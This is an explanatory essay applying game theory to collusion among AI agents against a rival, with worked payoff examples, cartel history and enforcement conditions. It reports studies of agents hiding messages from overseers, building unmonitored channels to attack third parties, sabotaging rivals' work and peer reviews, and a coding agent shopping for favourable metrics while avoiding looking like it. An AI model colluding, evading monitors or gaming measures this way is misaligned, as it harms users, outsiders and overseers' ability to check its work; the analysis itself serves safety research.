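# Collusion among AI systems against rivals: when it can enforce itself

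## What it means for AI systems to collude against a rival

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the parties involved at the expense of someone outside the group. Economists have studied it mostly among firms, which may agree to keep prices high or to force a competitor out of a market. AI systems now set prices, trade and negotiate alongside one another, so they can collude too. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe three ways that groups of AI systems can fail: systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that people want to compete may cooperate instead. They call the third failure collusion.

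The *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark*, by the programmer lechmazur, shows what acting against a rival can look like. Three large language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) race one another. In each round they talk in public, then each secretly picks a move of 1, 3 or 5 steps, and any that pick the same number stay where they are. Suppose that model C has settled on 5 steps a round, A on 3 and B on 1. A and B then ally against C, with A announcing that it will pick 5 from here on and B that it will pick 3. C would now collide with A by picking 5 and with B by picking 3, so it can advance only by picking 1. If it does, A's progress rises from 3 steps a round to 5 and B's from 1 to 3, while C's falls from 5 to 1.

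### The terms of game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party, called a player, gets a result that depends on what the others do. A strategy is a player's complete plan, with a move for every situation it might meet. People who train AI systems usually call this a "policy". A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In the race, the payoff could be a count of steps. If only finishing first matters, the payoffs are different, and A might do better to give up its own move to block C just short of the line.

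A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If payoffs are counted in steps, both arrangements in the race are Nash equilibria. In each, every number is picked by exactly one model, so a model that switches alone picks the same number as another and gets nothing. The alliance of A and B therefore needs nobody to enforce it. But the old arrangement was just as stable, and C could hold out at 5 for a while to try to get A to back down. During that time, C would lose one step a round and A would lose five. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium the players end up in, a question game theorists call equilibrium selection.

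Many agreements lack this built-in stability. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B defects, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. An alliance has these incentives when holding back the target takes effort and each member would rather leave that effort to its partner.

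In a repeated game, the same players play round after round, and their strategies can base each move on everything that happened before. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff received a round later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same payoff a round after that is worth 2.43. Defecting can reduce a player's later payoffs, because the partner may stop cooperating from then on. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that if δ is high enough, this prospect makes permanent cooperation an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma.

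### A formal definition

People usually take collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) require only the third, arguing that the harm is the same whether or not the systems intend or hide what they do. They study collusion in a partially observable stochastic game, which runs over many steps, changes partly by chance, and lets each player see only part of what is going on.

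Let π stand for the players' joint behaviour in some baseline, π′ for their new joint behaviour, and Uᵢ(π) for the total discounted payoff that player i can expect under π. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition as a list of conditions. The new behaviour π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

- there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody is both;
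- Uⱼ(π′) > Uⱼ(π) for every colluder j;
- Uᵢ(π′) < Uᵢ(π) for every victim i.

It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also Nash equilibria. The alliance in the step race meets all these conditions when steps are the payoffs.

The weak form compares two outcomes and does not address whether a member would do better by leaving. In a prisoner's dilemma with an added outsider who loses whenever the two players cooperate, mutual cooperation is weakly collusive relative to mutual defection, since both players go from 1 to 3 and the outsider is worse off. But either player could get 4 by defecting while the other cooperates, so cooperation should break down if they meet only once. The strong form, which does address whether an alliance is self-enforcing, rules this case out. It can still allow the same cooperation in a repeated game, when future losses outweigh the one-time gain from defecting.

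I think it is useful to require that the baseline also be an equilibrium, because otherwise two players who each learn to play a little better at C's expense would count as colluders, even if they ignored each other. If the baseline is a Nash equilibrium, no colluder could have raised its payoff by changing only its own strategy, so the gain has to come from several players changing together.

Even the strong form allows threats that aren't credible, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a punishment that the punisher would never find worth carrying out. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) includes punishment in its definition: the colluders earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, a third party ends up with less, and each player faces a course of punishment if it deviates. This is closer to what people mean by a cartel, but it leaves out alliances that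 hold without punishment, like the one in the step race.

### Objections to the definition

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, where they try to detect collusion from the internal activity of language models. They argue that Foxabbott and colleagues set intention aside but still rely on it in practice, because their definition needs a payoff for every player and so presumes that we know each system's preferences. Language models may have no coherent preferences, and nobody has shown that they act rationally on any they do have.

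Weak collusion can be tested reasonably well using scores that the experimenter keeps, without assuming anything about what the models care about. Zeng and Rudzicz do this in a card game of bluffing, where two players with a secret channel scored more and their opponents scored less than in games without it. Strong collusion is much harder to test, because whether a member would gain by leaving depends on what drives its behaviour, and scores may not capture that. Zeng and Rudzicz test only weak collusion because language model agents need not play Nash equilibria, and checking for one would take an analysis that they do not attempt. A partial check is to replace a member of the alliance with a program that defects and see whether it scores higher. If it does, the alliance is not an equilibrium in those scores. Repeated failures make an equilibrium more likely but do not prove one.

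Rose and colleagues also object to fixed roles, because an agent may be a colluder early in a game and a victim later. I think we can handle this by applying the same inequalities to part of the game instead of the whole, so that a betrayed partner counts as a victim in the later part. But we still cannot use the definition to reach a single verdict on a long game in which the roles keep changing.

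Harm to outsiders is a more serious problem for a definition that counts only harm to the agents. Rose and colleagues cite an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI built unmonitored channels between themselves and coordinated attacks on third parties, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No agent was worse off, so the incident has no victim under that definition. Adding the victim to the game as a player with a payoff but no moves fixes half of the problem. The other half is whether the agents gained, which they did only if progress on their assigned task counts as a payoff.

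Rose and colleagues propose an alternative definition that does not use payoffs. A group colludes if its members have communicated and all of them then take an action that some external party, such as the platform's operator, has classed as harmful. This definition is easier to apply to a real deployment, and it suits people who build detectors. But it cannot be used to assess whether the collusion will last, because without payoffs there is no way to measure how tempted each member is to defect.

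### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate with each other about it and tacit when they do not. In its 2025 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* makes much the same distinction, classing direct messages and centralised control as explicit, and observation and imitation as tacit.

German petrol stations are a likely case of tacit collusion. Many adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 on, and Hammond and colleagues report that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models the same possibility in a financial market, where learning alone, without intent or communication, can keep prices above the asset's value.

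An explicit agreement to collude is not necessarily firmer than a tacit one. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs, three models ran competing vending machines. Vending Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across all runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two, and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Agents may also discuss colluding and then not do it, a pattern that *Colosseum* (2026) calls "collusion-on-paper" and describes as common among Kimi-K2 models.

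The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may be less clear for AI systems. Two models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so that their explicit collusion looks tacit to observers. Hammond and colleagues add that decisions can line up because of a common cause, without any messages; two copies of one model are the obvious example. Such copies do not collude under the definition of Rose and colleagues unless they communicate or at least observe one another's moves, but they do under that of Foxabbott and colleagues if they gain and someone else loses. Whether an alliance holds depends more on the payoffs than on how its members coordinate, so Foxabbott and colleagues' payoff-based definition seems more useful here.

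### Who the victim is

Sellers who collude usually harm their customers, mostly by holding back from competing with each other. Analyses of this collusion often do not treat the customers as players. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), for instance, measures collusion by the sellers' profits alone, on a scale from 0 at the Nash equilibrium to 1 at the profits of a joint monopoly.

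A rival system is a different sort of victim. Holding it back, which I will call hindrance, often takes a deliberate act at some loss to the ally who does it, so each ally has a reason to leave hindrance to the other. The rival can also retaliate, as C could by refusing to leave 5, or offer one of the allies a better deal.

The victim may also be the systems' developer or whoever oversees them. Hammond and colleagues observe that many AI safety methods rely on systems not cooperating. For example, having one model check another's work fails if the two collude. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Unlike other victims, developers can change the game by retraining the systems or switching them off.

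Hammond and colleagues also allow for collusion between systems whose interests coincide but conflict with those of the people in charge. Such an alliance needs no enforcement, because no member is tempted to leave. Enforcement becomes a problem when the allies are also competitors.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

Cooperative game theory studies which groups form and what they do, assuming that some mechanism makes their agreements binding. Despite its name, non-cooperative game theory can also explain cooperation, but because it doesn't assume binding agreements, it has to show that each player prefers to cooperate. For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld rely mainly on non-cooperative game theory, even though they hope to achieve cooperation.

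The choice matters here because colluding AI systems can rarely take a partner to court, and no court would uphold an illegal price cartel. Results from the cooperative branch show which alliances would be attractive if promises were binding, but not whether members would keep those promises. Some of these models also leave out the victim. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that each agent cares only about who is in its own group. That is reasonable for teams that divide up a task, but the purpose of an alliance against a rival is to affect someone outside the group.

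## When it pays to hinder a rival instead of only competing with it

Ordinary competition harms rivals too. If two agents bid for the same block of computing time, the loser goes without, but the winner bid because it wanted the computing time and would have been at least as well off if the other agent had never turned up. In sabotage, the rival's loss is what produces the gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics, draw the line in the same place: effort raises a player's own chance of winning a prize, and sabotage lowers someone else's. They write the expected payoff of player i as

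w₂ + pᵢ(e, s)·Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here w₂ is the loser's prize, Δw is how much more the winner gets, and pᵢ is i's chance of winning, which depends on everyone's effort e and sabotage s. The last term is what i spends on its own effort and sabotage. The players' chances add up to 1, so any chance of winning that a sabotaged player loses goes to the other players, including those who took no part in the sabotage.

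In the 1890s, John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen purely to hinder rivals. They sold nothing themselves, but followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling their orders. Patterson paid for this alone. When several competitors hinder the same rival, they also have to agree on who pays.

### An example with three regimes

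Suppose agents A, B and C share contracts worth 90 per period and get 30 each. A and B can each pay c to take 12 from C. Half of that goes to A and half to B, no matter which of them paid. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B hinders C | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A hinders C** | 42 − c, 42 − c | 36 − c, 36 |
| **A does not** | 36, 36 − c | 30, 30 |

C gets 6 if both A and B hinder it, 18 if only one does, and 30 if neither does. Whatever B decides, A gains 6 from hindering C and loses c. B also gains 6 when A hinders C, but A ignores this if it cares only about its own payoff.

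If c is below 6, A and B each hinder C without any agreement. With c = 4, A gets 38 when both hinder C and would get 36 if it alone stopped. A and B don't need to talk or even know about each other. To C this looks like an alliance, but it is not collusion if we require the baseline to be an equilibrium, because leaving C alone is not an equilibrium here.

If c is between 6 and 12, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 8, they get 34 each if both hinder C and 30 each if neither does. But if only B hinders C, A gets 36 and B gets 28. So neither hinders C if they meet only once, though repeated dealings can sustain an agreement to do so.

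If c is above 12, A and B are worse off hindering the rival, even when they do it together. With c = 14, each would end up with 28, less than the 30 it had at the start.

These thresholds assume that the damage lasts for one period. If hindering C once took 12 from it in every period from now on, the benefit would be worth 6/(1 − δ) to A alone, which is 60 when δ = 0.9, and 120 to A and B together. Permanent damage can therefore justify a much higher cost, but at any cost between 60 and 120, hindrance would still benefit the pair and not either member alone.

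Hindrance is also wasteful. With c = 8, C loses 24, A and B gain 4 each, and the remaining 16 is spent on hindering C.

### Free-riding on hindrance

Hindering C is what economists call a public good for C's rivals, because each of them benefits whether or not it helped. An agent that leaves the work to others is free-riding.

The more rivals share the gain from hindering a target, the less reason any one of them has to act alone. Suppose one act takes d from the target, and its n rivals, including the one who acts, share that amount equally. The actor gets d/n, and the rivals together get d. They need an agreement whenever the actor must give up an amount between d/n and d. With two rivals, that is the upper half of the range from 0 to d, and with ten, it is the upper nine-tenths. For example, if the actor gives up 4 to take 12 from the target, acting alone is worthwhile with two rivals,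 since the actor gets 6, but not with four, since it gets 3. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) likewise concludes that sabotage in lobbying is a "small number" phenomenon because it also helps the other contestants.

An alliance can make hindering a rival more worthwhile by counting its members' gains together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Reviews Gate Access* for peer review at large AI conferences, where reviewers often have competing papers of their own. A reviewer who pushes a good paper below the cutoff frees one place, and the proof assumes that each of the |Q| rejected papers in line is equally likely to get it. If q of those papers are the reviewer's, the reviewer gains q/|Q| acceptances on average. A ring of k reviewers with q papers each gains kq/|Q|. Each act of sabotage is therefore five times as valuable to a ring of five as to a lone reviewer,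 while the risk that an audit catches it stays the same.

The multiplication works only if members value one another's acceptances. A member that cares only about its own papers still gains q/|Q| and still has a reason to leave sabotage to the others. So the proof shows how attractive a ring would be if its members kept to the joint goal, but not whether they would keep to it.

### Raising a rival's costs

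Which regime applies depends on how much the allies must give up to harm a rival. A large firm that cuts its prices to ruin a small one loses money faster than its victim does. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argue that making the rival's business more expensive to run is often better. A rival with higher costs produces less, so the firm can raise its price or market share straight away, even if the rival never leaves the market. Raising a rival's costs can also cost the firm almost nothing, for example when a compulsory product standard shuts rivals out. Some of these measures are hard to reverse, which makes a threat to use them more believable.

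Their model has one dominant firm, with a share σ of the market, and many small competitors that take its price as given. Some action raises the competitors' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC, and raises the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. For small changes that leave demand as it was, the action is sure to pay if

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ))

where ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ how strongly the competitors expand their supply. The right-hand side is the amount by which the dominant firm can raise its price and still sell as much as before. If it has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the denominator is 3. Adding 3 to the competitors' costs then lifts the price by 1, so the action pays if the firm's own costs rise by less than 1. If customers buy the same amount at any price, ε is 0 and the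 price rises by the full 3.

Any seller that escapes the cost increase can also charge the higher price, even if it did nothing to cause the increase. A firm with half the market may get enough of the benefit to act alone, while several small firms may each wait for another to act.

Some ways of raising a rival's costs need cooperation from parties who don't compete with it. Salop and Scheffman mention an American case in which the retailer Broadway-Hale may have induced several suppliers to stop selling to its competitor Klor's. Each supplier that agreed lost a customer, so Broadway-Hale presumably had to make agreeing worthwhile. AI agents that depend on one another for data or tools could similarly be asked to stop supplying a rival.

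It is sometimes hard to tell from outside whether an agent is hindering a rival or competing for a resource. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, analyse firms that buy more of an input than they need, which makes it more expensive for everyone else. An agent that reserves computing time it cannot use would be doing the same. A reasonable test is whether the agent would still reserve that much if doing so had no effect on its rivals, but an observer would need to know the agent's plans to apply this test.

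### Joint predation

Predatory pricing, in which firms sell cheaply until a competitor gives up and then charge more, is one of the costlier kinds of hindrance because the firms take certain losses first and profit only later, if at all. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused their Japanese competitors of conspiring to do this for about two decades. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a conspiracy far harder to carry out than predation by a single firm, because each member has "a strong incentive to cheat, letting its partners suffer the losses". After those two decades, the American companies RCA and Zenith still had the two largest market shares, which the Court took as strong evidence that no such conspiracy existed.

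The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993) gives a rough measure of free-riding. Liggett, which had introduced cheap generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own generics at a loss to push Liggett's prices up and so protect the profits that all the big companies made on branded cigarettes. Brown & Williamson would have borne the losses alone, but the Court noted that it would have shared the later profits with every other company, including Liggett, in proportion to market share. Because its share never exceeded 12%, Brown & Williamson would have broken even only if each dollar it lost earned the industry more than eight dollars.

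But a firm's gain from hindering a rival need not be proportional to its market share. Brown & Williamson sold 11.4% of branded cigarettes, yet 20% of the smokers who switched to Liggett's generics had been smoking Brown & Williamson brands. If it won back sales in that proportion, the industry would have had to gain only five dollars for Brown & Williamson to recover each dollar it spent. The rival that loses most to the target has the best reason to act alone and is the least likely to free-ride in an alliance. The Court still found that Brown & Williamson had no reasonable prospect of recovering its losses.

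### How shipping cartels shared the cost of a fight

Courts and economists have often inferred from these incentives that joint predation hardly ever happens. Scott Morton (1996), in *Entry and Predation*, tested this on three cartels that ran shipping between Britain and South Africa, India and the Far East from 1879 to 1929. No antitrust law restrained them, and many of their contracts and letters survive. New lines tried to enter the routes 47 times, and the cartels started a price war in 14 of those cases. Six of those 14 entrants gave up, and the cartels let the other eight in. A typical war lasted three months and halved freight rates to the ports the newcomer served.

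A line less than five years old was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a price war with the cartels than an older line with otherwise similar characteristics. Scott Morton argues that a newcomer's age should make no difference if low prices after its arrival are just competition. Young lines usually had little cash in reserve. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, add that the cartels were 40% less likely to attack entrants whose owners had high social status.

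The letters show intent more directly. When the Strick Line entered the Bombay trade in 1903, the minutes of one cartel meeting recorded a plan for "specially punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates". Scott Morton had no cost records, so she could not establish that the cartels sold below cost, and 47 cases is a small sample for statistical analysis. But together, the cases and the letters are good evidence that groups of firms deliberately fought outsiders.

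To deal with free-riding, members of these cartels made direct payments to one another, and many also pooled revenue. Each line typically paid half its freight revenue into a common fund, which paid it out in agreed shares. A line whose rates collapsed during a price war would therefore have passed part of the loss on to the others. In the fight with Strick, the British India line agreed to carry goods onward from Bombay to the Persian Gulf for about a third of whatever rate the lines from Manchester accepted for the whole journey, so it too earned less when they cut their rates.

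Sharing the cost would also help A and B. If c is again 8 and they agree to split the cost of every act of hindrance, hindering C costs A only 4 and still brings it 6, so A does it whatever B does. The same holds for any cost up to 12. But once A has acted, B would rather not pay its half. The shipping lines had signed contracts, and they could watch one another fairly well, since no line could hide an extra ship and the brokers who arranged cargo often worked for several lines. AI agents would need some comparable way to see what a partner had spent.

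The cartels also had a cheaper way to hinder newcomers. They refunded about 10% of a merchant's freight bill for a six-month period if the merchant used only cartel ships during that period and for the next six to nine months. Anyone who tried a newcomer's ships lost the rebate. This let the cartels raise a newcomer's cost of winning customers without a price war, which broadly fits Salop and Scheffman's argument.

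### Deterrence that pays for itself

Rivals do not always free-ride on an effort that benefits them all. Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, study established firms that want to keep a newcomer out and do not cooperate with one another. In their model, the firms deter entry by producing so much that a newcomer could not make a profit. Each firm earns revenue from what it produces, so it is willing to contribute, and the firms never do too little to deter entry. They may even keep the newcomer out when all of them would have earned more by letting it in.

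The first of the *Essays in industrial organization* shows that when the firms' products differ, the firms can end up letting the newcomer in even though each would earn more if they all kept it out. Both outcomes are equilibria in that case, so the firms don't need anyone to enforce an agreement. They only need a way to move together from one equilibrium to the other, and talking may be enough for that.

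In the example with A, B and C, suppose an agent that hinders C also gains a private benefit b. It will then act alone whenever c is below 6 + b. Computing time is a plausible case, because an agent that takes it can use it and also keeps it from the target. We should expect agents to hinder a rival without any agreement mostly where the same act also benefits them directly.

### Language model agents in a ring

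All of this assumes that agents correctly weigh gains against losses. Li and colleagues used their conference game to test whether language models do this. Fifty agents, including two rings of five, submitted papers and reviewed one another's for ten rounds. A reviewer could lower a competing paper's score, at a 1% risk of an audit that would suspend the reviewer for two rounds.

Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 75% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders if they belonged to a ring, and 12% if they did not. For Qwen3.7-Flash, the figures were 30% and 13%. This is roughly what the proof predicts, because Li and colleagues had told ring members to maximise the acceptances of the whole ring. That instruction also removes the free-rider problem, since a member that values its partners' gains as its own has no reason to leave the sabotage to them.

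Li and colleagues then told ring members to count only their own papers. Under this instruction, a selfish agent should sabotage no more than an outsider would, and a numerical agent programmed to maximise its own payoff showed no increase. Language models in the ring still sabotaged more than outsiders did, at 39% of opportunities against 12% for DeepSeek and 26% against 15% for Qwen. Li and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that language models favour their own group.

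If this carries over to other settings, language model agents may hinder a common rival even in the range where the payoffs favour free-riding. But the instructions described the ring as an informal alliance, which the models may have read as a hint about how to behave. Ring members also gave one another's papers top scores in about 95% of cases, so they may have treated attacks on outsiders as part of the same bargain.

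### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also sabotage one another without forming an alliance. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a Python program in a different programming language. Each copy had its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

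The three could not all succeed, so each was bound to get in the others' way by doing its job. They were competing for a resource, but every model that Anthropic tested soon mistook this for deliberate obstruction and retaliated. Copies disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. The mistake seems to have mattered a good deal, because in the episodes that ended well, the copies worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile.

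Anthropic classed an episode as ending by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Some episodes never settled. The models differed a great deal:

- With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.
- With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not settle.
- Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

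The Mythos models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards, so greater ability did not simply make the models more peaceful. In some runs, the winner gave up its victory and agreed to a truce.

No two copies are reported to have allied against the third, and they had little reason to. Even if two had shut out the third, they would still have wanted different languages, and only one could have had its choice. A and B in the example can split what C loses, but these copies had nothing to split. In a pricing experiment in the same publication, where higher prices benefited every seller, Claude agents colluded almost immediately. The coding experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will sabotage rivals over a resource that only one of them can have, but weak evidence about whether they would form an alliance when the allies could all gain from it. It also used copies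 of a single model, which may reach a truce more easily than agents from different developers would.

Many of the truces ended with the copies cleaning up their malicious code and asking a human to step in, but not all were good for the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a contest over which language ran the program fastest. The copy working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When it won, the other two conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

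## How repeated dealings can hold an agreement together

In the example with a cost of 8, A and B get 34 each if both hinder C and 30 each if neither does. If only B hinders C, A gets 36 and B gets 28. A one-time deal to hinder C therefore fails, but an agreement can last if A and B expect to deal with each other again and care enough about later payoffs.

### How patient the allies must be

Suppose A and B agree to hinder C in every period, and to stop for good if either ever fails to do so. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Suppose also that each sees at the end of every period what the other did.

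If A keeps to the agreement, it gets 34 in every period. If it defects, it gets 36 now and 30 in every later period. Defecting therefore gains A 2 now and costs it 4 in each period after that. After discounting, the later losses add up to

4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ)

A has no reason to defect if this is at least 2. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 4δ ≥ 2 − 2δ, and so

δ ≥ (36 − 34) / (36 − 30) = 1/3

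The numerator is the defector's immediate gain. The denominator is the difference between its payoff from a period of free-riding and its payoff from a period of ordinary competition. Waiting to defect later doesn't help A, because it would face the same choice then. The threat is also credible. Once B has stopped, A would get only 28 by hindering C alone, so A stops too.

For other costs between 6 and 12, the minimum δ is (c − 6)/6. This is only 1/6 at c = 7, so almost any ally is patient enough, but it rises to 5/6 at c = 11.

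δ can be low because an agent is impatient or because the relationship may end. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), which models reviewers who trade inflated reviews of each other's papers, calculates δ by multiplying the ordinary time discount factor by the probability that the relationship survives to the next round. An agent that values the next round's payoff at 95% of this round's and has an 80% chance of still dealing with the same partner has a δ of 0.76. AI systems may not be impatient in the way people are, so their δ could depend more on the chance of meeting the same partner again.

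The threshold in the reviewers' model also falls as cooperation takes less effort. Writing a convincing inflated review used to be the hard part, and language models have made it easy. Two reviewers who could not have sustained the exchange before may be able to now, even if nothing else has changed.

### False alarms and unnoticed defections

In the example, A can tell from its own payoff whether B kept to the agreement, because A gets 28 instead of 34 if B stopped. If contracts also come and go by chance, A may mistake bad luck for a defection.

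Suppose that such a false alarm ends the agreement with probability e in each period, even though both allies have kept to it. Let W be what the agreement is worth to A beyond permanent competition. A gets 4 more than under competition this period, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − e, so

W = 4 + δ(1 − e)W, which gives W = 4 / (1 − δ(1 − e))

A defector gets 6 more than under competition, but only once. Loyalty is better if W is at least 6, or

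δ(1 − e) ≥ 1/3

With e = 0.2, δ has to be at least 0.42 instead of 0.33. If e is above 2/3, no amount of patience is enough.

Defections can also go unnoticed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers who detect a partner's price cut only with some probability ρ, and who carry on as before if they miss it. In the example, A would still gain 2 by defecting, but would lose the later 4 per period only with probability ρ. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2ρ). δ must be at least 0.5 if B notices half of A's defections, and at least 0.83 if it notices one in ten.

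If the allies punish permanently, false alarms can greatly reduce the value of their agreement. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 40 to each ally without false alarms, but only about 14 if e = 0.2. If A and B instead suspend the agreement for just one period after each alarm, it is worth about 34 to each. The threat of losing one period is still just enough to deter defection, provided that real defections are always noticed.

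Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel held together by temporary punishments of this kind. The firms cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces but also if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time before returning to collusion.

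No firm in this model ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand causes each price war, but they fight it anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. They may also accept less than the full monopoly profit in normal times to make wars less frequent or shorter. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance of setting off a war in any normal week, and a war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year. Green and Porter say these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

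If two AI agents hinder a third, stop for a while and then start again, the pauses could be holding their alliance together, though someone watching for collusion may think the alliance keeps collapsing.

### Bribes from the target

C loses more to the alliance than A and B gain from it, so it may try to buy one of them off. Suppose C offers A a one-off payment b to leave it alone this period. If A accepts, it gets 6 + b more than in a period of competition, and nothing extra after that. Loyalty is worth 4/(1 − δ) more than permanent competition. A therefore stays loyal if

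4 / (1 − δ) ≥ 6 + b, or δ ≥ (2 + b) / (6 + b)

If A is offered a bribe of 4 to defect, the lowest discount factor δ at which it stays loyal rises from 0.33 to 0.6. At δ = 0.9, staying loyal is worth 40 to A and defecting without a bribe is worth 6, so A will defect for any bribe above 34.

C gains much more than it pays for this bribe. It gets 18 instead of 6 in the period when A defects and B does not yet know, and 30 instead of 6 in every later period. At δ = 0.9 these gains are worth 12 + 24 × 9 = 228. B loses 6 in the first period and 4 in each later one, which is worth 6 + 4 × 9 = 42. Even if B offered A the whole 42 to stay, C would only have to raise its bribe to just over 76.

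C can outbid B because hindrance is costly and doesn't change the total value of the contracts, which is 90 whoever wins them. A and B together spend 16 per period on hindrance, and C can offer A a share of what they would save by stopping. This holds for any cost of hindrance above zero.

Short punishments make bribery cheaper. If A and B stop colluding for only one period after a defection, A loses 3.6 at δ = 0.9 and will defect for any bribe above 1.6. But C gets a short break, worth 33.6, and has to pay again for the next one. An alliance should punish briefly if it expects many false alarms and for longer if its target is rich.

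This assumes that A and C can trust each other. If C pays first, A can take the money and go on hindering it. If A defects first, C has no reason to pay, because the alliance is already over and A would not hinder C alone. Paying in instalments does not solve the problem, since C would stop paying as soon as B had given up. Instalments could work if A and B could restart the alliance at any time, but then C would be paying for protection indefinitely. Other agents might also form alliances against C just to be paid to stop.

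Payments that a platform or program carries out automatically would remove the need for trust. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games like the prisoner's dilemma under different rules. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they met once and 0.80 when they could first agree on contracts that paid players according to their moves. This suggests that language models can use conditional payments well when the experimenter enforces them. But A and B could also use such contracts to bind themselves to each other. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that players often have nothing to transfer that is worth as much to the recipient as to the giver.

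C may not have the money, either. It earns 6 per period while both rivals hinder it, so a bribe of 34 is almost six periods' income. If the hindrance continued, its total future income would be worth only 60 at δ = 0.9. C could borrow against the 228 it stands to gain if a lender believed that A would keep its word. Otherwise, its best chance to pay is early, before the alliance has drained its reserves. An overseer that rewards agents for reporting an alliance does not have this problem, and its reward enters the formula in the same way as b.

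### What the folk theorem allows

Permanent competition is the harshest punishment available in the example. B cannot push A's payoff below 30, because A can always stop hindering C, and B's only other option is to hinder C, which helps A. So 30 is A's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold A to if A responds as well as it can. If B could also attack A directly, A's minimax payoff would be lower and B could threaten a harsher punishment.

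The folk theorem states that any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if the players are patient enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves this for equilibria with credible threats. The proof covers all two-player games, but with more players it needs a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward members for carrying out a punishment.

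Very unequal deals are therefore possible. Suppose A hinders C in every period, while B does so only in every second period. A then averages 31 and B 35, both more than under competition. But A must be more patient than B for the deal to hold. With grim trigger, A needs a δ of about 0.77, while 0.26 is enough for B.

It is also an equilibrium for A and B never to hinder C. In a synthesis of folk theorems, Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of possible outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about the future. So an alliance against C could be stable, but these theorems give no reason to expect one.

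Researchers use models of learning to study which equilibrium firms are likely to reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) models competing firms that learn from past play. Competition is always an equilibrium in this model, but the learning process favours collusion. When the firms are all alike, their joint profits can come close to those of a monopoly. This result comes from one model of learning, and language model agents may not learn this way.

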